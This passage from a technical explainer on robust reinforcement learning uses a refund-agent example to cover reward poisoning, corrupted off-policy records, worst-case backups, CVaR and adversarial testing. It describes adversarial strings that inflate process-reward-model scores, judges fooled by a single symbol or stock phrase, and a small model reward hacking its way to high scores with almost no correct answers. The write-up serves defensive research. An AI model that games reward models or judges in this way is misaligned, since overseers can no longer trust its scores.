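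A shop might add a second model that reads each conversation and scores "refund" and "check". The fraudster wrote half of that conversation, so the same lies can mislead both models. A model that reads only the courier's records would be a better safeguard, as long as the fraudster can't alter them.

### Reward models and judges

Developers also train models specifically to give scores, such as process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three that score mathematical reasoning. Two, from the Skywork family, estimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed, which makes them value functions. The third, from the Qwen family, looks for the first mistake, and its lowest step score becomes the score for the whole solution.

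Rewording a solution rarely changed its score by more than 0.1, but the models were much less reliable at detecting bad logic. When Tiwari and colleagues paired a solution with an unrelated question, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model typically lowered the solution's score by about 0.8, while the Qwen model's score hardly changed.

They then searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The average score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same strings also raised scores on problems not used in the search. The average score from the larger Skywork model rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and the score from the Qwen model fell.

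The Qwen model still failed a different test. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model with a process reward model's score as its only reward. The scores rose above 0.9, but fewer than 4 per cent of the answers were correct. Training on Skywork scores produced elaborate but flawed reasoning, and training on Qwen scores produced very short solutions that avoided mistakes by including almost no content. Low accuracy is unsurprising for a small model on problems from a hard mathematics competition, but the scores did not reflect it. The training algorithm found the reward models' weaknesses by searching for higher scores, without anyone attacking them deliberately.

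The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that studies have found solutions padded with correct but unnecessary steps, or cut down to very few. It lists a code-generation method that rewards reasoning only when running the program confirms the result. This check is harder to influence than a second reading of the text because fluent reasoning cannot change what the program does.

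Many developers use a general-purpose language model as a judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges comparing an answer with a reference solution could accept an answer containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Training judges on such examples greatly reduced the problem. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judges trained this way almost never accept empty answers and otherwise perform about as well as GPT-4o.

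The same survey describes a test of 15 attacks and seven defences on 12 judge models. Changing only the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so a result for one judge may not hold after someone edits its instructions. One of the two most effective defences changes how the judge's input is split into tokens, which makes the judge less accurate on harmless inputs. The other uses a language model to detect attacks, which is expensive.

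Unreliable judges can also distort the results of security tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on the outputs of attacked models with 6,642 human-verified labels. Earlier studies had reported high agreement between judges and people, but attacks change how a model writes, and judges often did little better than chance on the resulting text. Many attacks appeared more successful than they were because the judge counted harmless output as harmful. FraudBench, the banking test described earlier, could have the same problem because a language model graded its transcripts.

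Finding a scorer's mistakes and training on them helps it avoid similar ones. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), training on discovered failures, about 5 per cent of the examples, made a reward model more robust with little loss of usefulness. The method does not guarantee robustness against undiscovered failures.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to insert mistakes that a process reward model would miss, while training the reward model to catch them. Language models that used the resulting scores to choose their reasoning steps were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than when they used the strongest earlier reward model. This result measures how useful the scores are for solving problems, and the reward model's resistance to attack could be quite different. The training also needed a program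 to compare each altered step with a reference solution, so that what counted as a mistake did not depend on either model.

### False rewards during learning

Agents that keep learning from their users after release can be attacked through reward poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the rewards that an agent learns from. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot that compliments a user and treats the user's reaction as its reward. An honest user thanks the chatbot, which teaches it to repeat the compliment, but an adversary can pretend to be angry to make it stop. A refund agent trained on customer ratings would have the same weakness, because fraudsters could give it one star whenever it checked their claims.

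Zhang and colleagues cite Tay as a real example, but Microsoft's account does not describe corrupted rewards, so Tay is at best a loose match.

Their analysis assumes that an attacker can change every reward, but by no more than Δ. They prove that, in the long run, no sequence of such changes can move a value estimate by more than Δ/(1 − γ), the same limit that the simulation lemma gives for reward errors. To reverse the ranking of two options, the attacker can lower one estimate and raise the other. The agent will therefore eventually learn the best policy anyway if

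Δ < (1 − γ) × (smallest gap between the best and second-best options) / 2

If the values of trusting and checking differ by 2 in every state and γ is 0.9, the agent is safe only against changes smaller than 0.1. A larger gap gives more protection, so Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards that clearly separate good options from bad ones.

Above a second, higher threshold, an attack can always succeed, but it may take a long time. In a five-state example, an attacker who followed a fixed rule and changed rewards by up to 0.2 needed about 9,400 steps to impose a bad policy. An adaptive attacker, who could see the agent's current value estimates and change rewards by up to 1, needed about 30 steps. The larger changes explain part of the difference, but Zhang and colleagues also show that the time a fixed rule takes can grow exponentially with the number of states, while an adaptive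 attack takes only polynomial time under some conditions.

Hiding the agent's design offers limited protection. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack that needs no prior knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm and does nearly as well as one with full knowledge. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) shows that corrupting the rewards at a small fraction of training steps can make several widely used deep learning algorithms learn poor policies. These attackers could tamper with any reward, whereas a customer can usually falsify only their own. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) extends the problem to the human preferences that developers use to train language models.

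Defenders can adapt too. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, model a repeated game in which the attacker and the defender each adjust their methods after every round. They measure how far the defender falls short of one that used the best fixed setting in hindsight. Defences that ignore how the attack works can fall short by a constant amount per round. If the defender has a model of the attack, its total shortfall over T rounds grows only in proportion to √T, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. This guarantee assumes that the defender learns after each round how well its policy did on the true rewards, so it would not apply to a shop that has only the poisoned ratings.

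### Poisoned records

Before deploying a new policy, an operator can estimate its value from records collected under an old one. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it is common where trying out a bad policy would be dangerous. An adversary who alters the records could get a bad policy approved or a good one rejected.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2022), Lobo, Singh and colleagues used simulated medical and control tasks to test how much an attacker could distort value estimates by altering the data. The attacker knew the data, the policy and the evaluation method, and made small changes to the records that most influenced the estimate. Changing 3 to 5 per cent of the recorded states produced errors of more than 340 per cent in an HIV treatment task and 100 per cent in a task of driving a car up a hill.

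Some estimators were much more robust than others. Importance sampling gives each recorded conversation a weight that reflects how likely the new policy was to take the same actions. Suppose ten conversations each earned a reward of 10 and have a weight of 1, and an attacker raises one weight to 21. An estimator that divides the weighted total by the number of conversations then gives 30, while one that divides by the sum of the weights still gives 10.

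Lobo and colleagues suggest that this second kind of division explains why two of the five estimators they tested were hardly affected. The protection is limited. If the heavily weighted conversation had earned −100, the second estimator would still give −67.

Another estimator, which combines importance sampling with a learned value function, was among the least robust. The value function and the weights both came from the same records, so the attacker could corrupt each separately and had two ways to influence the result.

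### Learning from partly false rewards

*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) studies temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy through one-step backups, when an adversary can corrupt the rewards. At each step, with small probability ε, the adversary replaces the reward with any number it chooses.

An adversary who can corrupt any fraction ε of the rewards above zero can provably make the ordinary algorithm converge to any value function the algorithm can represent. Suppose checking a claim is worth 8 and 1 per cent of the recorded rewards are false. If each false reward is −792, the average is 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 792 = 0. Limiting rewards to at least −100 would keep the average at 6.92 or more, but many tasks have no natural limit.

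Robust-TD replaces the ordinary average with a median of means. It keeps only every τ-th reward, so that the remaining ones are nearly independent. It then divides these into equal groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. If 297 of 300 rewards are 8 and the other three are false rewards of −792, the ordinary average is 0. In 30 groups of ten, at most three groups contain a false reward, so the median is still 8.

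Robust-TD applies this procedure to the part of each update that depends on rewards, using all the rewards so far. If the result is implausibly large, it substitutes zero. After T steps, the mean squared error in the fitted weights is at most on the order of

τσ²G/T + εσ₁²G, where G = K/(ω²(1 − γ)²)

Here σ and σ₁ reflect the scale of the problem, including the size and spread of the true rewards, and K is the number of features. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Only the first term disappears with more data. The frequency of the false rewards still matters, but their size no longer does.

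No algorithm can avoid this kind of error entirely. Maity and Mitra prove that for any method there is an environment in which, with probability at least one half, the error is at least a constant times ρ√ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the share of false rewards and ρ is an upper bound on the standard deviation of the true rewards. Because of the square root, a hundredfold cut in false rewards, from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, reduces this minimum error only tenfold.

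Rare states are a particular problem. If the agent stores a separate value for each state, ω is the share of visits that go to the least visited one. Reducing that share from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 makes the bound on the squared error 10,000 times larger, although Maity and Mitra have not shown that the true error grows this fast. They also assume that every reward is equally likely to be false. A fraudster could submit false ratings only for three-order claims. Those ratings could outnumber the honest ones for that claim while making up a tiny share of the total, and the fraudster would then control the median.

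The method also needs bounds on the mean and variance of the true rewards in advance, as *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) points out. That paper moves from evaluating a fixed policy to learning the best one. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also covers corrupted states.

For the refund agent, a robust average can hide real fraud. Suppose the records show that paying on trust earned 10 in 99 per cent of cases and lost 100 in the rest. If the losses are real, paying on trust is worth 8.9 on average. If an adversary invented the losses, it is worth 10. The records are the same in both cases, so any estimate made from them must be wrong by at least 0.55 in one of the two.

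A median of means can lead to the wrong choice when the losses are real. Suppose 3 per cent of 1,000 claims are fraudulent and the shop divides the claims into 200 groups of five. At most 30 groups contain a loss, so the median for trusting is still 10. The true value of trusting is 6.7, less than the 7.76 the shop would earn by checking. To find out whether the losses are real, the shop needs evidence the adversary can't write, such as its own bank statements.

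## Computing values for the worst case

A shop with complete and accurate records can still misjudge a fraudster if everyone in the records was honest. One remedy is for the agent to consider a range of possible customers, not only those in its data, and to value each option assuming the least favourable one. Backups then carry these lower values to earlier states.

### The robust Bellman backup

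A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities in an ordinary one with an uncertainty set, which contains every set of probabilities the designer considers possible. An imaginary opponent, usually called nature, sees the agent's policy and then picks the probabilities from the uncertainty set that give the agent the lowest expected return. The agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value.

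Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, derived a backup for this problem by splitting nature's choice in two. Nature picks the probabilities for the present step and for all later steps, but the later choices can't affect the present reward. If the present choice also places no limits on the later ones, nature can minimise the return from each possible next state separately. The result of that minimisation is the robust value of the next state, so only the present choice remains:

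V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here U(s, a) is the set of next-state probabilities nature can choose from when the agent takes action a in state s. The ordinary backup for an optimal policy is the same formula with a single p. Each robust backup also multiplies the difference between any two value functions by at most γ, so repeated backups converge to a single value function.

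Suppose the refund agent learned only from honest customers, but the designer allows for a fraud share of up to 5 per cent. At the claim stage, the lowest value of trusting is 10 − 110 × 0.05 = 4.5, and the lowest value of checking is 8 − 8 × 0.05 = 7.6, so the agent checks. A new chat starts two steps before the claim stage, so its robust value is 0.81 × 7.6, or about 6.16. The shop will average at least that much per chat as long as fraudsters make up no more than 5 per cent of customers.

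The extra computation is modest for small problems. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that a simple search finds the worst case in each backup for several kinds of uncertainty set, adding only a logarithmic factor to the running time. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states and ten actions, ordinary value iteration took about 4.7 seconds and the robust version took between 8.2 and 8.9, both in just over 150 rounds. With 2,000 states, the times were 136 and 650 seconds, though Iyengar calls these results preliminary. For other uncertainty sets, the computation can still be prohibitive in practice, according to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

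### The contamination set

The 5 per cent example uses a contamination set. The designer takes the probabilities p̂ estimated from benign data and lets nature replace a fraction δ of them:

U(s, a) = all mixtures (1 − δ) × p̂ + δ × q

Nature can choose any q from a stated list of possibilities, so it puts all of q on the outcome with the lowest value. The minimum therefore has a simple form:

robust value = (1 − δ) × expected value + δ × lowest value

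For a single decision, this is the weighted average of benign and adversarial values used earlier, with an assumed adversary share δ in place of a measured one. The ranking of trusting and checking therefore changes at the same share, about 1.96 per cent.

The designer has to decide which outcomes nature may choose after each option. In the refund example, the lowest value of checking should be 0. If the designer instead lets nature choose the worst outcome anywhere in the system, the lowest value is −100 for both options. Checking is then worth 0.95 × 8 − 5 = 2.6 and trusting is worth 4.5, so an agent meant to be robust chooses to trust.

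The same thing happens over many steps. If nature can send the agent to the same worst state after any action, the δ term is the same for every action and can't affect the choice between them. If rewards also depend only on the state and action, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent with a discount factor of γ(1 − δ). At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the discount factor falls to 0.855, which shortens the effective horizon from ten steps to about seven but doesn't protect the agent against fraud.

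### Minimax backups

A zero-sum Markov game gives the other party moves of its own. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a 1994 paper, Littman let the value of an action depend on the opponent's action o as well as the agent's:

Q(s, a, o) = r(s, a, o) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a, o) V(s′)

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

Here π gives the probability of each of the agent's actions. The contamination backup gives most of the weight to the benign estimate, but the minimax backup does not use how often the opponent has chosen each action. The minimax backup is less pessimistic than the contamination backup about chance events, because the opponent controls only o. If a courier loses one delivery record in 100, a minimax agent still assumes a 1-in-100 chance of loss.

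The agent may also need to randomise. Suppose it can ask for either a photo or a courier's statement, and a fraudster has time to forge only one of them before writing in. An agent that always asks for the same document loses 100 to a fraudster who knows this, while one that picks at random loses 50 on average. Randomising has no advantage when the players take turns and each sees the other's last move.

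Littman tested the minimax backup in a soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Two players move at the same time, and a player loses the ball by moving into the other's square. Two agents learned with minimax-Q, which uses this backup, and two with ordinary Q-learning, which treats the opponent as part of the environment. Each agent trained for a million steps. For each method, one agent trained against a random player and the other against a second learner of the same design. Littman then trained a separate challenger to beat each finished policy. The table shows the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

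| Opponent in the test | Minimax-Q, trained on random play | Minimax-Q, trained on a similar learner | Q-learning, trained on random play | Q-learning, trained on a similar learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-written program | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Its own challenger | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The four policies look equally good against random play. The two Q-learning policies never scored against their challengers, because Q-learning produces deterministic policies and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies fell short of the expected break-even result, which Littman attributes to stopping training too early. One Q-learning policy did very well against the hand-written program, but only because it happened to learn a defence that stopped that program completely.

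The minimax policies also scored more slowly. In 100,000 steps against random play, the Q-learning agent trained on random play won about 11,200 games, while the minimax-Q agent with the same training won about 6,500. The percentages don't reflect this difference because they leave out how long each game took.

### Rectangularity

The robust backup depends on rectangularity, the assumption that nature's choice at one step does not limit its later choices. In the strictest form, (s, a)-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each pair of state and action. In s-rectangularity, it chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can be linked.

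In the forgery example, (s, a)-rectangularity lets nature decide that the fraudster has forged whichever document the agent asks for, the photo or the statement. Asking for either is then worth −100, and randomising doesn't help. Under s-rectangularity, the designer can specify that only one document is forged, so randomising is worth −50. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) connects (s, a)-rectangularity to games in which players see each other's moves, and s-rectangularity to games in which they move simultaneously, as in Littman's soccer.

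Both forms can make an agent far too cautious in a long conversation. If a designer believes that 5 per cent of customers are dishonest and sets δ to 5 per cent at every step, the chance of at least one bad step in 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Suppose a bad step ends the conversation with a loss of 100, a good conversation earns 8, and turning a customer away earns 0. The robust value of serving a customer is then about −61, so the agent would refuse to serve anyone. Applying the 5 per cent once to the whole conversation gives a value of 2.6.

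Lowering δ to about 0.26 per cent per step brings the chance of a bad step back to 5 per cent per conversation, but this lower value underestimates persistent fraud. If a fraud needs two dishonest steps, such as a false claim and then a forged photo, the chance of two or more bad steps in 20 is about 0.12 per cent. A dishonest customer can lie at both steps, so the correct figure could be as high as 5 per cent.

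Iyengar gives an example of the problem. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and then reveals its colour. The chance of red is one in three. But a rectangular model allows the mixture of blue and green to differ between the two announcements, as if there were two urns. If the urn holds between 15 and 45 blue balls, the calculated chance of red can fall to 20 per cent. An agent using this model would undervalue a bet on red even though it knew the odds.

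Whether nature should choose again depends on how quickly the real situation changes. Iyengar contrasts road traffic, where conditions may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, with a data network, where messages return before conditions can change. Similarly, one customer's honesty is little evidence of the next customer's, but the same person sends every message in a conversation.

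Iyengar also proved that if an agent responds the same way each time it visits a state, the worst case is the same whether nature can change the probabilities on each visit or has to fix them once. This removes part of the problem, but it doesn't link nature's choices in different states, so it doesn't help with the urn or the dishonest customer.

### Relaxing rectangularity

Without rectangularity, an agent can gain by learning about its opponent. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent returns every second step to a state with two actions. One action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and nature chooses only once which is which. At γ = 0.9, the best policy that ignores history picks at random and earns 2.37. A policy that tries one action and then sticks with the better one earns 4.29. If nature could swap the actions before every choice, trying one would not help the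 agent choose later.

This gain makes the problem much harder. Grand-Clément shows that the best policy may depend on the whole history. The best action in a state can also depend on the distribution of starting states, so there may be no single policy that is best for every such distribution. Even calculating the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

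Grand-Clément covers several compromises. One, called "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice," limits how many times the probabilities can differ from their estimates. Suppose a 20-step conversation normally has a total reward of 8, and each bad step lowers it by 10. If every step can be bad, the worst case is −192. If at most two can be, it is −12. Another compromise, k-rectangularity, lets earlier events affect which probabilities are still possible but keeps the number of different situations small enough to track.

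In r-rectangular sets, a few hidden factors determine the probabilities in many states, and nature varies these factors instead of varying each state's probabilities separately. This suits the refund case, because one factor could stand for the share of dishonest customers and affect the claim, the photo and the courier's statement together. The designer still has to specify the factor and how far it can vary.

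### Building the set from data

Designers often want the data to determine the size of the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), an earlier paper with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, builds a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence and then finds the policy with the best worst case in that region. Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui also use confidence regions, measuring the distance between two distributions by their relative entropy:

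D(f ‖ p) = Σ f(x) log( f(x) / p(x) )

With n records of a state and action, and m possible next states, a 95 per cent region has a radius of about c/(2n), where c is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With two possible next states, c is 3.84, so 100 records give a radius of about 0.019. With 500 possible next states, c is about 552, and the same radius requires about 14,400 records of each state and action. A robust agent with too little data for its number of possible next states will therefore prepare for many things that could never happen.

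The refund agent has the opposite problem, because it stops being cautious long before it sees a fraudulent claim. Suppose its outcomes are "honest" and "fraudulent", and all n recorded claims were honest. The region then contains every fraud share up to about 1.92/n. After 100 honest claims that limit is about 1.9 per cent, just below the break-even share, so the robust agent starts to trust. In an exact calculation the switch comes at about 150 claims, because the approximation is poor when there are no recorded frauds.

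Swapping f and p in the formula makes this worse. The distance is then infinite for any distribution that gives any probability to an outcome absent from the data, so a region centred on records with no fraud contains only distributions without fraud, whatever its radius. Nilim and El Ghaoui avoid this by requiring a reference distribution that gives every outcome some probability, and the designer has to supply that distribution.

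They also describe a version that combines the records with prior beliefs, which works like adding imaginary records. Adding five imaginary frauds to 100 honest claims gives an estimated fraud share of 4.8 per cent, while adding them to 10,000 honest claims gives only 0.05 per cent. All these regions allow for sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, but more data doesn't reduce the chance that different people will turn up next month.

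### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 5 per cent level is the average of the lowest 5 per cent of returns. Suppose 1 per cent of the refund agent's recorded customers were fraudsters. The worst 5 per cent of outcomes from trusting are then 1 per cent at −100 and 4 per cent at 10, so the CVaR is (−100 + 40)/5 = −12. For checking, they are 1 per cent at 0 and 4 per cent at 8, so the CVaR is (0 + 32)/5 = 6.4.

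CVaR is also a worst case over an uncertainty set. At level α, it equals the lowest average that can result from reweighting the recorded outcomes when each outcome's probability can be multiplied by at most 1/α. At 5 per cent the limit is 20, so the fraud share can rise from 1 to 20 per cent. Trusting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, as before.

Under CVaR at 5 per cent, checking becomes the better choice once about one recorded claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, compared with about one in 51 under the ordinary average. If the data contains no fraud, CVaR doesn't help, because it multiplies an estimated fraud probability of zero by 20.

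CVaR also takes more data to estimate than the average does. In a sample of 1,000 claims, each additional fraud lowers the average value of trusting by 0.11 and the CVaR by 2.2. The random error in the CVaR is 20 times as large, so estimating it to the same precision takes about 400 times as many claims.

In tasks with several steps, the designer also has to decide whether to apply CVaR to the total return or at every step. Applying it at every step can multiply the assumed probability of a bad event by 20 each time, which can make the agent overcautious, just as a large δ can.

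### Pessimistic offline learning

Pessimistic learning, mentioned earlier as the usual remedy for untested options, needs a rule for how far to lower each estimate. The simplest rule is a lower confidence bound:

pessimistic value = average return − c × (standard deviation / √n)

Suppose 1 per cent of customers in the records were fraudsters and c is 2. With 100 records of each option, the bound is about 6.7 for trusting and 7.8 for checking, so the agent checks. Returns from trusting vary much more, which makes their average less certain. With 1,000 records of each, the bounds are about 8.2 and 7.9, so the agent trusts. The agent switches at about 430 records per option.

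As data accumulate, the bound approaches the ordinary average, because it guards against errors in estimating that average. Even with unlimited records, CVaR stays at −12 for trusting and still favours checking.

Conservative Q-learning applies a similar idea to neural networks, where the agent can't count its visits to each state. During training, it pushes down the values of actions that the current policy favours and pushes up those of actions in the records. For a single decision with a separate value for each action, the result is

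adjusted value = average return − k × ( μ(a)/β(a) − 1 )

Here μ(a) is how often the policy being penalised chooses action a, β(a) is how often it appears in the records, and k sets the strength of the penalty.

This corrects the overestimated value of quick refunds on expensive orders, described earlier. The records contain no such refunds, so the penalty on that option has no upper limit and the agent checks instead.

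For ordinary missing parcels, the penalty can favour the wrong option. Suppose all the recorded customers were honest, and staff paid 90 per cent of claims immediately and checked the rest. If the policy being penalised chooses each option half the time and k is 1, the adjusted values are about 10.4 for trusting and 4 for checking, which loses value because staff rarely did it.

### The same refund data under each rule

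The table applies these rules to the refund agent when 1 per cent of the recorded customers were fraudsters. The contamination rule uses the benign payoffs of 10 and 8 as its expected values, and the lower confidence bound assumes 1,000 records per option.

| Rule | Trusting | Checking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.9 | 7.92 | Trust |
| Lower confidence bound | 8.2 | 7.9 | Trust |
| CVaR at 5% | −12 | 6.4 | Check |
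| Contamination at 5% | 4.5 | 7.6 | Check |
| Minimax | −100 | 0 | Check |

If the fraud share stays at 1 per cent, the mean gives the right choice and the last three rules each cost the shop about 1 per claim. If the share rises to 10 per cent, checking earns 8.2 more per claim than trusting. CVaR and contamination can be seen as insurance against that rise.

Now suppose the fraudsters are removed from the records, so that every recorded claim is honest.

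| Rule | Trusting | Checking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 8 | Trust |
| Lower confidence bound | 10 | 8 | Trust |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 8 | Trust |
| Contamination at 5%, lowest payoffs taken from the records | 10 | 8 | Trust |
| Minimax, lowest payoffs taken from the records | 10 | 8 | Trust |
| Contamination at 5%, lowest payoffs supplied by the designer | 4.5 | 7.6 | Check |
| Minimax, lowest payoffs supplied by the designer | −100 | 0 | Check |

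CVaR and the confidence bound favor trusting because it has been tried often and has never failed. The two robust rules also favor trusting if their worst case comes from the records. They favor checking only if someone specifies that trusting could lose 100.

A designer could supply the same fact to a pessimistic method. A confidence bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, for example, uses the range of possible payoffs instead of the spread in the records. If the designer states that trusting can return from −100 to 10 and checking from 0 to 8, an agent using a 95 per cent bound checks until it has about 3,900 records of each option, all from honest customers. After that it trusts, because the bound is calculated on the assumption that future customers will resemble past ones.

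The designer can set the −100 without knowing how fraudsters behave. The shop's prices show how much a false refund would cost, and the courier contract shows what evidence a check would produce. Choosing δ is harder, because records from honest customers contain no information about it. In this example, any δ above 1.96 per cent gives the same decision, so a rough figure is enough.

### Whether robustness costs benign performance

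In the refund example, checking loses 2 on every honest customer. Researchers disagree about whether robustness always requires a loss like this. Much of the debate concerns attacks on what an agent observes, such as small changes to the pixels of a game screen. In these attacks, the true state stays the same, but the adversary can replace the agent's observation with any other within a small distance of it.

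Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that robustness to such attacks doesn't have to reduce performance when there is no attack. They assume that the adversary can only substitute observations for which the best action is the same as in the true state, and prove that the ordinary optimal policy is then also the best policy under attack. This follows quite directly from the assumption, because an agent that always takes the best action for what it sees will also take the best action for the true state.

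Li and colleagues instead attribute trained agents' failures under attack to the training loss, which averages errors and so can leave large ones in a few states, as with the three-order claim. They show that optimal robustness requires making the largest error small, and they replace the usual loss with one that approximates the largest error. They test this loss in one value-based and one policy-based algorithm, on Atari games and simulated robots, and report better results than earlier methods both with and without attacks.

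The assumption fails wherever a small change in the observation changes the best action. Li and colleagues argue that such states make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks, and that strong image attacks in their experiments usually left the best action unchanged. But an adversary can visit these rare states often. Suppose the shop pays claims under 50 euros at once and checks the rest, and an adversary can make a price look one euro lower. This affects only orders between 50 and 51 euros, which might be 1 per cent of honest orders, but a fraudster would order something for 50.50 every time.

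*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) gives an example in which the best route depends on how well the agent can see. The agent can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. Making the agent respond consistently to similar images doesn't solve this, because it has to choose a different route long before it reaches the difficult part. An agent that always prepares for fog will take longer on clear days.

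One established defence for such cases alternates between training the agent and training an adversary, which Nakanishi and colleagues say doubles the amount of experience needed. They avoid the extra experience by calculating the adversary's values from the agent's own. When the constraint on the adversary is softened, the adversary's value function is the agent's worst-case value function with the sign reversed. Training this way takes less experience, but an agent trained for fog still takes the longer bridge.

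Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, are less optimistic about existing methods than Li and colleagues. They argue that agents which maximise their worst-case value are too conservative when there is no attack or only a mild one. Training an agent to take the same action on similar observations avoids much of this problem and makes attacks succeed less often. But successful attacks do as much damage as before, and with high-dimensional observations, no method can guarantee the same action for all similar ones.

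They instead have the agent estimate which true states could have produced its observation. They define the adversarial counterfactual error as a policy's value without an attack minus its value under attack, and train the agent to keep an estimate of this error small while earning a high return. The agent cannot control part of the error, because the attack changes the distribution of the next observation. If the attack changes this distribution by at most 1 per cent at each step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, their bound limits this part to 9 per cent of the highest possible value.

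Belaire and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, Atari games and a highway-driving task, against attacks that planned one step ahead and attacks that planned further. They report that it clearly outperformed earlier defences. They also report that, on a simulated running robot, one earlier defence that trained with a learned adversary needed 2 million frames of experience, while two that trained without one needed less than 40 per cent as many. Another adapted to its attacker over 800 complete runs, which would be impractical for a self-driving car.

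The attacks in these experiments change what the agent sees by small, bounded amounts, so the results don't settle how much performance a refund agent would lose by being made robust. But they suggest which mistakes it could correct without such a loss. For example, an agent that refunds one order twice in a three-order claim loses money with both honest customers and fraudsters. Paying once is best in either case, so correcting the estimate helps with both, as Li and colleagues would expect.

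The false claim of a missing parcel violates their assumption completely, because the best response depends on whether the customer is honest, which the message doesn't reveal. The shop can accept the loss of 2 per honest customer, accept some fraud, or look for evidence that separates honest customers from fraudsters.

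## Searching for adversaries, to measure values and to train against them

A robust value depends on how badly the other party could behave, which the designer may not know. One way to find out is to search for behaviour that makes the agent fail. An operator can use the search to measure how low the agent's value can go, and a developer can train the agent against the opponents the search finds.

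### What random testing can show

Suppose the refund agent handles 300 random test conversations without paying a false claim. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent, so the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, n trials without a failure give a 95 per cent upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

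The limit holds only for the population the test conversations came from. Even with simulated fraudsters, it covers only the tactics the simulator produced. In the earlier example, where one phrasing in 10,000 makes the agent skip its check, a set of 300 random phrasings would miss that phrasing 97 per cent of the time.

Random testing also requires a very large number of trials when a single failure does great harm. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car maker for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. It would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car was worth selling. For 95 per cent confidence, the 3/n rule gives about 300 million miles.

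### Learning where an agent fails

To test agents more efficiently, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the probability that an agent will fail from a given starting situation. This prediction is the value function of an adversary that receives a reward of 1 whenever the agent fails.

A good agent's own record contains too few failures to train such a network. After 300,000 episodes of training, one of their agents, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. They therefore used the records of earlier versions of the same agent, which had fallen more often. The training run had already produced these records, so collecting them took no extra work.

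To find a failure, the program draws a batch of random starting situations and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this with new batches until the agent fails. In the median case, random testing took 1,000 episodes before a simulated car crashed and 110,000 before the humanoid fell, while testing with the predictor took 5 episodes for the car and 33 for the humanoid. For the humanoid, that cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

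Uesato and colleagues also tried restarting the agent from every situation where it had failed during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none with one humanoid agent. That agent had learned to handle those situations but still fell in others. A shop that retests its agent only on past frauds could miss new ones in the same way.

The predictor can also help to estimate how often an agent fails. The tester deliberately includes too many risky situations and then corrects for this by weighting the results:

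estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w × (1 if the agent failed, 0 if not)

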